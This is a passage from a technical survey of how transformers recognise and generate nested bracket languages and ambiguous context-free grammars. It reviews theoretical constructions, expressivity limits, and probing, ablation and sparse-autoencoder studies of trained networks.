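A wrong depth lowers the score by more than 2, an opening bracket adds 2, and a later position adds at most 1. Being recent therefore cannot make up for being at the wrong depth or being a closing bracket, so the latest opening bracket at the right depth has the highest score. These are the scores for `( ) [ { }`, computed at the last position with D = 2 and n = 10. The start token counts as an opening bracket at depth 0.

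| Position | Token | Depth | Depth term | Position term | Opening term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 0 | 75.9 | 0 | 2 | 77.9 |
| 1 | `(` | 1 | 80 | 0.1 | 2 | 82.1 |
| 2 | `)` | 0 | 75.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 76.1 |
| 3 | `[` | 1 | 80 | 0.3 | 2 | 82.3 |
| 4 | `{` | 2 | 71.6 | 0.4 | 2 | 74.0 |
| 5 | `}` | 1 | 80 | 0.5 | 0 | 80.5 |

The correct bracket scores only 0.2 higher than its nearest rival. An ordinary softmax would give `[` about 50% of the weight and `(` about 41%, which is a poor basis for choosing between `]` and `)`. Yao and colleagues assume a head that reads only from the highest-scoring position, and show that softmax can imitate one if all the scores are multiplied by a large enough factor. A factor of 50 would be enough here, because it would widen the lead to 10 and give `[` more than 99.99% of the weight. The lead comes from the term j/n, so it shrinks as the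 maximum length grows, and the factor has to grow with that length.

The second MLP can then compute which tokens may legally come next from the current depth and the type of the bracket on top of the stack. If the head attends to the start token, the stack is empty and the string may end.

To check a string instead of continuing it, the network needs a third layer and a small change to the lookup. A closing bracket lowers the depth by one, so the network must look for an opening bracket at the depth just before the closing bracket. The third layer collects any errors.

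The construction needs numbers with about log n bits, because fewer bits can't give n positions different codes. Yao and colleagues prove that networks whose heads each read from a single position need this precision even when brackets nest only two deep. But each layer stores only about log k numbers per token, however deep the nesting. A recurrent network needs memory proportional to D log k because it must store the whole stack, while a transformer can reread earlier tokens. The transformer's running time, however, grows with the square of the input length.

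### One layer for each level of nesting

Yao and colleagues also give a construction that doesn't count depth. It repeatedly crosses out adjacent pairs of matching brackets. Each token carries one bit that records whether it is matched and another that records an error. In every layer, one head finds the nearest unmatched token to the left and another finds the nearest to the right. The layer then compares each opening bracket with the token found on its right, and each closing bracket with the token found on its left. If one opens and the other closes, both are marked as matched when their types agree and as errors when their types differ. If both open or both close, neither changes in that layer.

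In `[ ( ) { } ]`, the first layer matches the round pair and the curly pair. It can't match the square brackets yet, because the nearest unmatched token to the right of `[` is `(`, another opening bracket. The second layer ignores the pairs already matched, so it matches `[` with `]`. A third layer checks that every bracket has a partner and that there are no errors. In `[ ( ] )`, the first layer detects an error because the nearest unmatched token to the right of `(` is `]`, a closing bracket of a different type.

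Each layer removes at least one level of nesting, so D matching layers and one checking layer are enough for depth D. Yang and colleagues work through the case of one bracket type and depth 2, where two rounds of matching are enough. *An Algebra of Transformers* (Wang, Wang and Kang, 2026) uses a network of this kind as a test case for verifying transformers by algebraic rules.

The method can also predict the next bracket if the network places an extra token at the end of the prefix. After `( ) [ { }`, one round of matching removes `( )` and `{ }`, leaving `[` as the nearest unmatched token to the left. The network doesn't need to compare depths, because the matching has already removed the earlier bracket at depth 1.

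A trained network's number of layers therefore limits which method it can be using. Ten levels of nesting require ten rounds of matching, so a two-layer network that is accurate on Dyck-(20, 10) must use another method, at least on the deeper strings. The two-layer lookup handles any depth up to D without more layers, but it relies on an accurate count and on distinguishing similar depth vectors.

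### Limits on unbounded nesting

Both constructions assume a maximum nesting depth. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, had proved that transformers of a fixed size are limited without one. The paper's two results rest on different assumptions and differ in strength.

The first concerns hard attention, in which each head reads only the position with the highest score. The numbers of layers and heads stay fixed as the input grows, but nothing else is restricted. Weights may be of any size, numbers may have unlimited precision, and each position may compute any function. Hahn proves that no such network can recognise Dyck-1, let alone Dyck-2, at every length.

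Hahn's proof fixes a small share of the input symbols so that they attract the attention of the first layer's heads. Those heads then attend to almost nothing else, so each first-layer vector depends on only a few inputs. Repeating this for each layer makes the output depend on a bounded number of symbols, however long the string is. For brackets, Hahn sets the first fifth of the string to `(` and the last fifth to `)`. The remaining symbols can still make the string balanced or unbalanced, but almost none of them affect the output. This step fails when nesting depth is limited, because a long string of length n that starts with n/5 opening brackets exceeds any fixed limit. This is why Yao and colleagues can recognise Dyck-(k, D) with hard attention.

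The second result covers ordinary softmax attention in a network without layer normalisation. It assumes that the layers, heads and weights stay fixed as the input length n grows, that position encodings stay bounded, and that the MLPs are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in their input changes their output at most proportionally. Under these conditions the attention scores are bounded, so each position receives at most a constant divided by n of the attention weight. Changing any one symbol except the last therefore changes the final vector by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

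This is a problem for Dyck-2 because changing a single `[` to `(` in a long prefix can change the required next closing bracket from `]` to `)`. The network's outputs for the two prefixes become almost identical as the length grows, so it can't be confident and right about both. Hahn concludes that its average cross-entropy stays above the best possible value by at least some fixed amount. This doesn't rule out perfect accuracy, since a network could still favour the right bracket by a tiny margin every time. Hahn notes that ruling it out would have settled a long-standing open problem in complexity theory.

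This argument doesn't depend on deep nesting, so it still applies when depth is limited. The two-layer lookup avoids this argument by breaking its other assumptions. The lookup's scores grow with the maximum length, and layer normalisation can magnify a difference of size 1/n to a constant size. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) uses layer normalisation in the same way to bring the cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero on two simpler languages, one of bit strings with an odd number of 1s and the other of bit strings that start with a 1. Yao and colleagues also extend their two-layer network to unbounded Dyck-k by giving it the maximum length as an extra input, but they doubt that training would find this version.

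Hahn also notes that, for any chosen length, some transformer handles all strings up to that length perfectly. The proofs show only that the transformer's size or weights must increase with that length.

### Why one layer is not enough

A different kind of proof shows that the lookup needs a second layer even when nesting is shallow. In *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024) imagine splitting a string of length N between two people. Alice sees the symbols at odd positions and Bob sees those at even positions. They want to decide whether the string is in Dyck-(2, 2) while exchanging as few bits as possible.

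Strings of side-by-side pairs are enough to show why this takes so much communication. For `( ) [ ] [ ]`, Alice holds the opening brackets `( [ [` and Bob holds the closing brackets `) ] ]`. They must check that the bracket types match at every position, and they can't guarantee a correct answer by exchanging a summary shorter than the list. For Dyck-(2, 2) as a whole, they must exchange at least N − 1 bits.

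A one-layer transformer would give them a cheaper way. A head's output is a weighted sum divided by the sum of the weights, so Alice and Bob can each add up their own share and exchange the totals. (They first exchange their highest scores, to keep the exponentials within range.) For a network with H heads, width m and p-bit numbers, this takes 3mH(p + log N) bits. If the network could recognise Dyck-(2, 2), this total would have to be at least N − 1, which gives

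mH ≥ (N − 1) / (3(p + log N)).

The width or the number of heads must therefore grow almost in proportion to the input length. The argument fails for two-layer transformers because the second layer's inputs at every position already mix Alice's symbols with Bob's. It also fails for recurrent networks, which read from left to right. The relevant split for them is between the first and second halves of the input, and a record of at most two open brackets carries all the relevant information from the first half to the second.

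In experiments on Dyck-(2, 2), one-layer transformers of width 256 were nearly perfect up to length 100 but struggled on longer strings, while two-layer transformers of width 64 were nearly perfect up to length 400. The theorem can't be the direct cause of this difference, although it suggests the same pattern. With one head and 32-bit numbers, its inequality rules out a width of 256 only for strings of more than about 36,000 brackets. A suitable one-layer network may well exist for length 400, but training didn't find it.

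### Lookup without position encodings

The two-layer lookup uses position both to recover depth from the average and to prefer the later of two brackets. In *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, Hayakawa and Sato (2024) prove that a causal mask and a start token can replace the position encoding for both purposes. In their network for generating Dyck-k, the first layer turns the start token's shrinking share of the average into a position code, the second computes depth, and the third looks up the bracket to be closed. The network's width grows only with log k, and the construction works for any nesting depth. Their criterion for generation is stricter than Yao and colleagues' because the network must approximate the true next-token probabilities to any desired accuracy.

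Recognition takes five layers. The second and third compute the depth and the depth plus one, because a closing bracket's depth is one less than its partner's. The fourth layer matches each closing bracket with its partner, and the fifth checks that there are no errors and that the final depth is zero.

Without a start token, a network with no position encodings cannot distinguish the prefixes `(` and `( (`. Hayakawa and Sato show that this matters only when a string begins with two identical tokens. If the first two tokens differ and the token embeddings meet a mild condition, a network can construct its own start signal. With this signal, a seven-layer network can generate all the Dyck-k strings whose first two brackets differ.

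The proofs assume real numbers with infinite precision, and Hayakawa and Sato leave open whether the networks would work with the 16-bit or smaller numbers now common. Like Yao and colleagues, they put layer normalisation inside the MLP, where standard transformers do not have it.

Training results support part of the theory. Hayakawa and Sato trained networks on Dyck-8 strings of up to 700 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 840. Networks with position encodings chose closing brackets more accurately at the training lengths but got much worse on the longer strings, whereas networks without them got only slightly worse. Yao and colleagues had found that performance on longer strings also depends on the kind of encoding. They trained networks on Dyck-(8, 10) strings of up to 700 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 1,400. Networks with learned or sinusoidal encodings failed on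 the longer strings, while those that used a single number proportional to the position, kept separate from the token's embedding, remained nearly perfect. Their theoretical construction uses the same encoding, but this success doesn't show that the trained network uses the same algorithm.

### Stack-like attention in trained networks

More direct evidence, from attention patterns, came before the construction. In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) trained two-layer transformers with four heads per layer on strings of up to 50 brackets. They put a start token before each string for only some of the networks. They scored whole strings by the same strict test as in the counting experiments. The table gives the percentage of longer strings that each kind of network got right.

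| Language | Lengths 76–100, no start token | Lengths 76–100, start token | Lengths 102–126, no start token | Lengths 102–126, start token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| Dyck-2 | 14.5 | 93.3 | about 0 | 58.8 |
| Dyck-3 | 32.6 | 93.2 | 5.5 | 66.9 |
| Dyck-4 | 42.9 | 93.8 | 9.1 | 72.4 |

The start token makes a very large difference when there are several bracket types, but almost none when there is only one. In networks with a start token, each position in the second layer put virtually all its attention on either the last unmatched opening bracket or the start token. Ebrahimi and colleagues interpret the start token as a stand-in for the empty stack. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head's attention has to go to some token even when no bracket is open.

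To measure how regular this pattern was, they ran a real stack alongside the network. They called the attention on a string compatible if, for every closing bracket that left something on the stack, some head gave its highest weight to the stack top. With the start token, compatibility was perfect at the training lengths and stayed high on longer strings. Between lengths 50 and 100, compatibility and accuracy fell together, with a correlation of at least 0.9.

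On Dyck-2, the networks without a start token had almost zero compatibility, even at lengths of 40 to 50, where they got nearly every string right. They must have identified the correct bracket in some other way that worked at familiar lengths but failed at longer ones. Stack-like attention was therefore not necessary for accuracy on strings like those in training. Wen and colleagues later found accurate networks without it on bounded Dyck languages too.

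It is also unclear how much the start token matters. Hayakawa and Sato saw no noticeable difference between networks with and without one. But they used a more lenient measure, which averaged over closing brackets instead of whole strings, and they used eight bracket types, so fewer strings began with two identical tokens.

Yao and colleagues argue that their construction explains the attention patterns. A network that has computed depth in its first layer can attend to the stack top in its second, and the pattern should become less regular in deeper strings, where the depth vectors are harder to learn. The networks that Friedman and colleagues studied fit this account in more detail. In the second layer, the direction of the keys and queries encodes depth, and their length increases with position, so the later of two brackets at the same depth scores higher. But the keys and queries also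 encode whether the depth is odd or even, which the construction doesn't require, and the first layer's values carry bracket type and position as well as the +1 or −1 needed for counting.

These results show where the networks attend and what their vectors contain, but not whether their predictions depend on attention to the top of the stack. Testing that requires an intervention, and Sharma and colleagues later ran one by cutting the attention link.

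## Which readable quantities the network uses

A probe may be able to read several quantities from a network trained on brackets, including depth and the type of bracket on top of the stack, even if the network uses only some of them. Sharma and colleagues intervened on small networks trained with many bracket types and concluded that these networks depend on attention to the stack top but not on depth. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* reports that networks trained on counter languages do depend on depth, since removing a single depth direction caused errors on almost every string. Differences in what the networks had to output and where the researchers removed the direction explain most of this conflict.

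### Cutting the link to the stack top

Sharma and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on 10,000 strings from Dyck-(20, 10), using widths of 16, 32 and 64. They also trained four networks of width 64 on harder languages, with up to 40 bracket types and up to 18 levels of nesting. They mainly measured long-distance accuracy, which counts only closing brackets whose partner is at least 10 positions back. All the networks scored at least 98.2%.

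In the harder languages, the second layer's head put 98–99% of its weight on the stack top. To test whether the predictions depended on this, the researchers masked that link by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax. Long-distance accuracy fell by 0.967 on average, compared with 0.014 when they masked a random link. The remaining accuracy was close to what guessing the bracket type would give.

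| Language | Accuracy before masking | Drop | Accuracy left | Guessing among k types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(20, 18) | 0.9999 | 0.954 | 0.046 | 0.050 |
| Dyck-(30, 14) | 0.9981 | 0.965 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Dyck-(40, 10) | 0.9993 | 0.977 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| Dyck-(40, 18) | 0.9986 | 0.972 | 0.027 | 0.025 |

This is strong evidence that the predictions depend on the link, but masking it also strengthens the head's links to all the other positions. Attention weights must sum to one, so the combined weight on those positions grows from 1–2% to 100%, and the head's output comes entirely from the wrong tokens. That output could override a weaker backup route to the right answer. The random-link control doesn't address this, because a typical link to another position carries only about 0.02% of the weight and removing it changes almost nothing.

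The researchers then used activation patching to find the step at which the bracket type reaches the position where the network predicts the closing bracket. They changed the type of one opening bracket and kept the cases in which the network then predicted the wrong closing bracket. At the position of that prediction, they copied residual-stream vectors from the original run into the run with the changed bracket. This restored the correct answer completely at any point after the second attention layer but had essentially no effect at any point before it.

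Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the complete recovery is "an architectural identity", since no later step moves information between positions. The failure at earlier points is the informative result, because it shows that the second attention layer brings in the type of the opening bracket. These pairs of strings can't show how the head finds that bracket, because their depths match at every position.

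A small experiment with English-like sentences gave similar results. The network had to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural when up to three prepositional phrases separated it from its subject, as in "the keys near the cabinet". Accuracy was above 99%, but masking the second-layer link to the subject lowered it by about 50 percentage points, roughly to chance, in three of four networks. The fourth, like one of the bracket networks, had learned a different circuit.

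### Probes for depth and distance

The claim that the network does not use depth rests on probes and ablations. The depth probe is a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The distance probe maps each vector to 32 numbers, so that the distance between two mapped vectors approximates the distance between their positions in the tree of nested brackets.

The researchers tested each probe on strings like those it was fitted to, on longer strings, and on more deeply nested strings. In the length test, they fitted the probe to strings of up to 64 tokens and tested it on strings of at least 128. In the depth test, they fitted it to strings with at most 4 levels of nesting and tested it on strings with at least 8. The table also gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a probe that does only as well as always guessing the average, and negative for one that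 does worse.

| Probe | Strings | Correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | familiar | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Depth | longer | 0.18 | −2.20 |
| Depth | deeper | 0.38 | −1.00 |
| Distance | familiar | 0.35 | −0.17 |
| Distance | longer | 0.18 | −1.98 |
| Distance | deeper | 0.19 | −1.18 |

A probe for the type of the stack top was right every time on all three sets. Sharma and colleagues call all three quantities decodable, but how well the probes read them varies widely. They prefer correlation to R² because the average depth rises from about 1 in the familiar strings to about 5 in the deeper ones, which inflates the squared errors. This is a reasonable defence of the results on unfamiliar strings, but it doesn't explain why the distance probe does worse than guessing the average on familiar ones. Depth was easier to read in the networks trained on harder languages, where R² ranged from 0.71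 to 0.89.

The timing of changes during training doesn't help identify which quantities matter, because the depth correlation, the attention to the stack top and the accuracy had all nearly reached their final levels after 5,000 of 500,000 steps.

In the ablations, the researchers removed from the residual stream the directions that the probes had found. Removing depth did not lower accuracy in the networks trained on harder languages. For distance, they removed increasingly large subspaces from a network of width 64 and compared the effect with that of removing random subspaces of the same size.

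| Directions removed | Drop, distance subspace | Drop, random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Surprisingly, the probe's directions matter less than random ones. This may be because a random subspace overlaps with the directions that encode bracket type, while the distance subspace mostly avoids them. It may also be that the vectors hardly vary along the probe's directions, so removing those directions changes little regardless of what they encode. Jiang recommends checking for low variance, and treats a single-direction ablation as uninterpretable if the direction carries less than three times the variance of a random one.

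Sharma and colleagues don't report that comparison, but one of their results suggests the concern applies to depth. When they restricted the depth probe to the ten directions along which the vectors vary most, R² on familiar strings fell from 0.44 to 0.08. Most of the readable depth signal therefore lies in directions with less variance.

### An ablation after the lookup

A more serious problem is that the ablation took place after the lookup. The probes read the output of the final block, and the appendix describes removing the directions in the same layer. By that point the second layer's head has already found the stack top and copied its type, and only the map to token probabilities remains. Removing depth there can't disturb the lookup, even if the lookup depends on it completely. The ablation is therefore not evidence against Yao and colleagues' two-layer construction, which uses depth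 to find the bracket, or against Friedman and colleagues' finding that trained networks encode depth in their keys and queries.

The output map still needs depth to rule out closing brackets at depth 0 and opening brackets at the maximum depth. Long-distance accuracy doesn't measure either ability, so it could stay the same even if the network had lost them.

Another result in the appendix shows how little this kind of ablation can establish. When the researchers removed the direction for the stack top's type from the residual stream, accuracy fell much less than when they masked the attention link. The prediction depends only on the final vector at that position, so a network that predicts the right bracket must have the bracket's type in that vector. The small drop therefore means that enough information about the type survived the ablation. It doesn't support the researchers' conclusion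 that the network uses the stack top in its attention pattern and not in the residual stream.

Jiang documents this failure. In a transformer trained to output depth on Dyck-2 strings, a probe read depth with 1.000 accuracy. After Jiang deleted the probe's direction, a newly fitted probe also reached 1.000. Across three tasks and five architectures, probe accuracy stayed within 0.02 of its original value after the first deletion in 58 of 60 runs.

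Sharma and colleagues tested the lookup directly in one experiment. They passed the probe's directions through the second layer's query and key matrices, removed the resulting components from every query and key, and recomputed the attention weights. The weight on the stack top, normally about 0.98, fell by 0.778 when they removed 8 dimensions, by 0.816 with 16 and by 0.890 with 32. Changing only the queries or only the keys also caused large drops. Keeping only these components also impaired the lookup, so they describe the directions as necessary but not sufficient for finding the bracket.

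This substantially qualifies the paper's main claim. Directions that seem to have no effect after the lookup matter a great deal to the lookup itself. But the size of the effect is hard to judge, because the researchers give no figures for removing random dimensions from the queries and keys. Removing 32 dimensions takes away half of a 64-dimensional head, which might disrupt attention whichever half was removed. Removing 8 random dimensions would be less likely to do so much damage.

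It is also unclear how much the result concerns depth. The depth probe has only one direction, so subspaces of 8 or more dimensions presumably come from the distance probe. The probes were also fitted to the output of the second layer, but that layer computes its queries and keys from the output of the first. A more direct test would remove depth information from the first layer's output, fit a new probe to check that it was gone, and then run the second layer.

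### Depth in counter languages

The evidence that networks use depth comes from Dyck-1 and the Shuffle-k languages, where different bracket types may cross. *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* describes linear probes that read the depth of each bracket type from networks trained on these languages. To check that a probe had found a real relationship, the researchers compared it with a control probe trained on scrambled labels. The difference in accuracy, called selectivity, was 48.8 percentage points for Dyck-1, and 68.7, 83.6 and 85.8 points for one of the bracket types in Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6.

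These results make it unlikely that the probes succeeded by chance, but they don't show that the networks use depth, and the 2025 paper makes no causal claim.

*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations* tests this on a transformer with one layer, four heads and a hidden width of 64. The network learned to predict which symbols could legally come next at every position in strings of 2 to 50 brackets, and it reached perfect accuracy on validation strings. For each bracket type, a linear probe then classified the network's final vectors by depth. The probe has one row of weights per depth class, and a singular value decomposition finds the direction that accounts for the largest share of those weights. The experiment removed this direction in steps, from none to all of it.

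Accuracy on whole strings fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Accuracy at individual positions fell less sharply. If a network is right at 90% of positions and its errors are independent, it gets only about 1.5% of 40-bracket strings entirely right, so whole-string accuracy can fall to nearly zero even when the network is right at most positions. The paper gives ablation results for Shuffle-2, 4, 6 and 8 but none for Dyck-1.

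The random control shows that the depth direction is special, but the network's design makes this almost inevitable. Shuffle-k always allows an opening bracket, and allows a closing bracket exactly when the depth of its type is above zero. The output layer decides this by applying a linear map and then a threshold, so it is itself a linear probe for whether the depth is zero. A separate depth probe fitted to the same vectors will probably find a similar direction, so removing that direction would remove the information the output layer uses.

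The altered vectors pass only through this output layer, with no further attention or MLP computation. So the experiment supports the claim that the output depends on depth information along this direction, but it can't show how the network computed that information. It also can't show whether the direction holds depth itself, depth divided by position (as in the averaging networks), or only whether any brackets are open.

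The paper also infers from the sharp collapse that the network has no other encoding of depth. This doesn't follow, because there may be a copy that the output layer doesn't use. Fitting a new probe to the altered vectors would show whether such a copy exists.

### What the network has to output

Both experiments removed depth after the last attention layer, so they tested whether the output layer reads it. The results differ because the networks had to output different things. The prefixes `( [` and `[ (` have the same depth for each bracket type. In Shuffle-2, either closing bracket may follow either prefix, so these depths are enough. In Dyck-2, the next closing bracket must be `]` after `( [` and `)` after `[ (`, so the network needs the type of the bracket on top of the stack.

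If this explanation is correct, removing depth information should affect a network trained to output depth, even on a Dyck language with several bracket types. Jiang trained four-layer transformers of width 128 to label every position of Dyck-2 strings with the current depth. Jiang then fitted a probe to the first layer's output, removed the probe's direction, and repeated the process on what was left. The remaining three layers ran on the altered vectors.

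Removing 32 directions in this way eliminated 83% of the network's accuracy above chance, compared with 4% for 32 random directions. Even after 100 directions were removed, a new probe could still read depth with 31% accuracy, against 9% for chance, so the 83% loss came from removing only part of the depth information. Removing 100 random directions also eliminated 59% of the network's accuracy above chance, which makes the comparison at 32 directions clearer.

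So depth mattered greatly in a Dyck language once the networks had to output it. They seem to have computed it by averaging, since all four heads in the first layer spread their attention almost evenly over the prefix, with a slight preference for recent tokens.

Jiang also compared four-layer networks trained to output depth with networks trained to output the contents of the stack. A probe could read the type of the item on top of the stack only from the networks trained on stack contents, as the explanation predicts. But in a pretrained model with 1.4 billion parameters, this difference disappeared when Jiang compared the two kinds of training at equal task accuracy. The training target may therefore affect what a small network stores more than it affects what a large pretrained network stores.

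The explanation covers what the output layer reads, but not how a network with many bracket types finds the matching opening bracket. The query and key experiment suggests that directions the output layer doesn't need still matter for finding it.

### Features that correlate but have no effect

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for features without choosing a quantity in advance, as they must for a probe. The autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each of the transformer's vectors as a combination of a few features from a large set, and researchers then look for features they can interpret. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, applied this method to the output of the first block in two-layer transformers trained on Dyck-2, on arithmetic expressions in prefix notation and on a simple fragment of English.

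Several features closely matched the structure of the strings. In the Dyck-2 network, one feature was active at depth 11 or more (correlation of 0.92 between its activity and that description). Two others indicated that no brackets of a particular type were open (0.93 and 0.81). In the arithmetic network, a feature marked where exactly one more expression was needed to complete the string (0.97).

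To test the arithmetic feature, Menon and colleagues fixed it at its maximum value, at zero or at the negative of its maximum while the network completed a string. If the network relied on the feature, a high value should have made it stop after one more expression. In all four reported examples, which needed between one and eight more expressions, the network produced the right number at every setting. Changing features for adjectives and other parts of speech in the English network also had essentially no effect.

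This result is better evidence that the network doesn't use a feature than the evidence Sharma and colleagues have for depth. The intervention came between the two blocks, so the second attention layer could still respond to it, and it both removed the true signal and inserted a false one. The result shows that the network ignores this particular feature, but the network may still use the count, since other features may carry it.

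Menon and colleagues report no such intervention for Dyck-2. The results would have been harder to interpret there, because replacing the network's vectors with the autoencoder's reconstructions reduced the share of valid generated strings from more than 99% to about half, even with the settings that worked best on average.

They then tried to train autoencoders to find features that do affect the output. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded the autoencoder when mixing the features of two similar tokens mixed the network's outputs in the same proportion. In the English network, this produced features with predictable effects, such as an adjective feature that altered how often nouns appeared when it was changed. However, the sentences quickly became ungrammatical once the mix of words had shifted much. The same method found no interpretable features for Dyck-2 or arithmetic.

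Menon and colleagues attribute this to the extra term, which favours features with a nearly linear effect on the output. In their English fragment, an adjective is always followed by a noun, so the MLP can predict a noun from the current word alone. Predicting a closing bracket requires attention to earlier tokens, and the softmax makes attention strongly non-linear. The method therefore tends to miss the features that attention uses, which a bracket network needs most.

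## Parsing ambiguous grammars: the dynamic-programming account

Strings from locally ambiguous grammars don't mark their nesting the way brackets do, so parsers usually use dynamic programming to recover it. According to an often-cited 2023 account, transformers trained on such strings learn something close to this algorithm.

### Filling in a table of spans

The simplest version of the algorithm answers a yes-or-no question for every span and every nonterminal. Number the gaps between tokens from 0, so that the span from i to j contains tokens i + 1 to j. DP(i, j, P) is true if the nonterminal P can produce that span. For a single token, the answer comes straight from the rules. For a longer span:

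DP(i, j, P) is true if the grammar has a rule P → Q R such that DP(i, k, Q) and DP(k, j, R) are both true for some split point k between i and j.

The algorithm processes spans of length one, then two, and so on, so the answers it needs are always already in the table.

The string a a a a, which defeated the greedy parser earlier, makes a small example. The recurrence needs rules with two symbols on the right, so a helper nonterminal X, meaning "an S followed by an a", splits the rule S → a S a into two steps. The rules that matter for this string become:

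```
A → a
S → A A
S → A X
X → S A
```

Each cell of the table lists the nonterminal that can produce the span from that row's start to that column's end.

| Start | End 1 | End 2 | End 3 | End 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | S (unused) | X (unused) | S |
| 1 | | A | S | X |
| 2 | | | A | S (unused) |
| 3 | | | | A |

The top right cell covers the whole string, which can split in three places. Splitting after the first token gives A and X, which fits the rule S → A X, so the string is grammatical. Splitting in the middle gives S and S, and splitting before the last token gives X and A, but no rule joins either pair. Tracing back from the successful split gives the string's only parse tree.

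Three of the ten entries play no part in that tree. One is the S over the first two tokens, which the greedy parser committed to. The algorithm can't skip these entries, because whether they are needed depends on the longer spans. To compute probabilities, a parser stores a number in each cell instead of a yes or no and adds up the contributions of all the splits. This is the first half of the inside–outside algorithm.

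A string of 300 tokens has 45,150 spans, and about 4.5 million ways to choose a span and a point at which to split it. Its parse tree has fewer than 300 phrases of two or more tokens, so most of a dynamic-programming parser's work goes into analyses that the final tree doesn't contain. This matters for judging what the experiments on transformers measured.

### Grammars built to defeat greedy parsing

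Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks the size of the smallest GPT-2 on grammars they designed to be hard to parse. Their main grammars have seven levels. The start symbol is at the top, the tokens 1, 2 and 3 are at the bottom, and each of the five levels in between has three nonterminals. Every rule rewrites a symbol as two or three symbols of the next level down, and all the rules for a symbol are equally likely. Six rounds of rewriting therefore produce at most 3⁶ = 729 tokens. In the hardest grammar, cfg3f, each nonterminal has three or four rules and the median string has 247 tokens.

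These grammars are hard because they have so few symbols. In cfg3f, nonterminal 7 can produce 3 1 2, but the same sequence also appears when a 9 that produces 3 3 is followed by an 8 that produces 1 2. As Allen-Zhu and Li point out, a parser that turns every 3 1 2 into a 7 will therefore make mistakes. The ambiguity is mostly local, since a complete string nearly always has only one tree.

Grammars with more symbols are much easier to learn. In one that Allen-Zhu and Li derived from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English sentences, a pair of neighbouring symbols often identifies its parent. A network with 135,000 parameters, compared with about 86 million in the main experiments, generated strings from this grammar with about 95% accuracy, whereas small networks couldn't learn cfg3f.

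They compared five designs, which differ in what determines the attention weights.

| Design | Source of the attention weights |
|---|---|
| Standard GPT | Token content, with a learned vector for each absolute position |
| Relative | Token content and the distance between the two positions |
| Rotary | Token content, with queries and keys rotated by an angle that depends on position |
| Distance-only | Distance alone, with learned weights |
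| Uniform | Nothing is learned: eight heads average over the previous 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 127 and 255 tokens |

The last two designs can't adapt their attention to the string. Allen-Zhu and Li included them to test how much a network can do without that ability.

Each network trained on 4.9 billion tokens of freshly generated strings. It then had to generate whole strings or complete strings from their first 50 tokens. An output counted as correct only if the entire string belonged to the language. The relative and rotary networks were nearly perfect, even on the hard grammars. The standard GPT didn't learn the two hardest grammars well. Both designs with fixed attention did better than the standard GPT on those two, though not as well as the relative network.

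A network could produce correct strings by memorising a small set, so Allen-Zhu and Li also tested variety. They looked for repeated sequences of nonterminals in the upper levels of 20,000 strings generated by a network trained on cfg3f, and found none. Finding no repeats among M random samples suggests at least on the order of M² possibilities, which here is 400 million, more than the number of parameters. They also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true next-token probabilities and the network's, which is zero if the two match exactly, and found it small. On the Treebank grammar it was below 0.01 for the network with 135,000 parameters and about 0.001 for one with 1.3 million, which generated correct strings 99% of the time.

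These results show that the networks approximate the right probabilities, which an exact parser would compute by dynamic programming, but not how the networks compute them. Allen-Zhu and Li make the same point, and look for evidence of the method in the networks' internal vectors and attention patterns.

### Reading nonterminals from the vectors

The network's training data contains no nonterminals, so if its vectors identify the phrase that each token belongs to, the network must have computed part of the parse. For each position and each level of the grammar, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a probe to predict the nonterminal above the token.

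An ordinary linear probe reads one vector at a time. That can't work at the first token of a phrase, because a network with a causal mask hasn't yet seen the rest of the phrase. The probe therefore combines vectors from the whole string:

prediction at i = Σᵣ Σₖ wᵣ(i, k) · fᵣ(Eₖ)

Here Eₖ is the last layer's vector at position k, and the sum over r runs over 16 linear maps fᵣ, each of which gives every nonterminal a score. The learned weights wᵣ(i, k) depend only on the two positions, not on the tokens, so the probe applies the same linear function to every string. If the weights depended on the tokens, the probe could search for phrase ends and do some of the parsing itself.

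The table gives its accuracy on cfg3f in percent. Level 6 is just above the tokens and level 2 is just below the start symbol. DeBERTa has no causal mask, and Allen-Zhu and Li trained it on masked-token prediction.

| Network | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| Relative | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
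| Rotary | 100 | 97.7 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| Distance-only | 100 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 93.5 | 93.9 |
| Uniform | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Untrained | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

The untrained network shows how much the probe can achieve with random features. It scores as high as 68.6% at level 2, where the probe chooses among three nonterminals, because position alone is a good clue there. Three of the four rules for the start symbol begin with nonterminal 20, so "20" is usually right for the early part of a string. The clearest evidence of parsing is at level 4, where the trained GPT-style networks score about 95% and the untrained one scores 45%.

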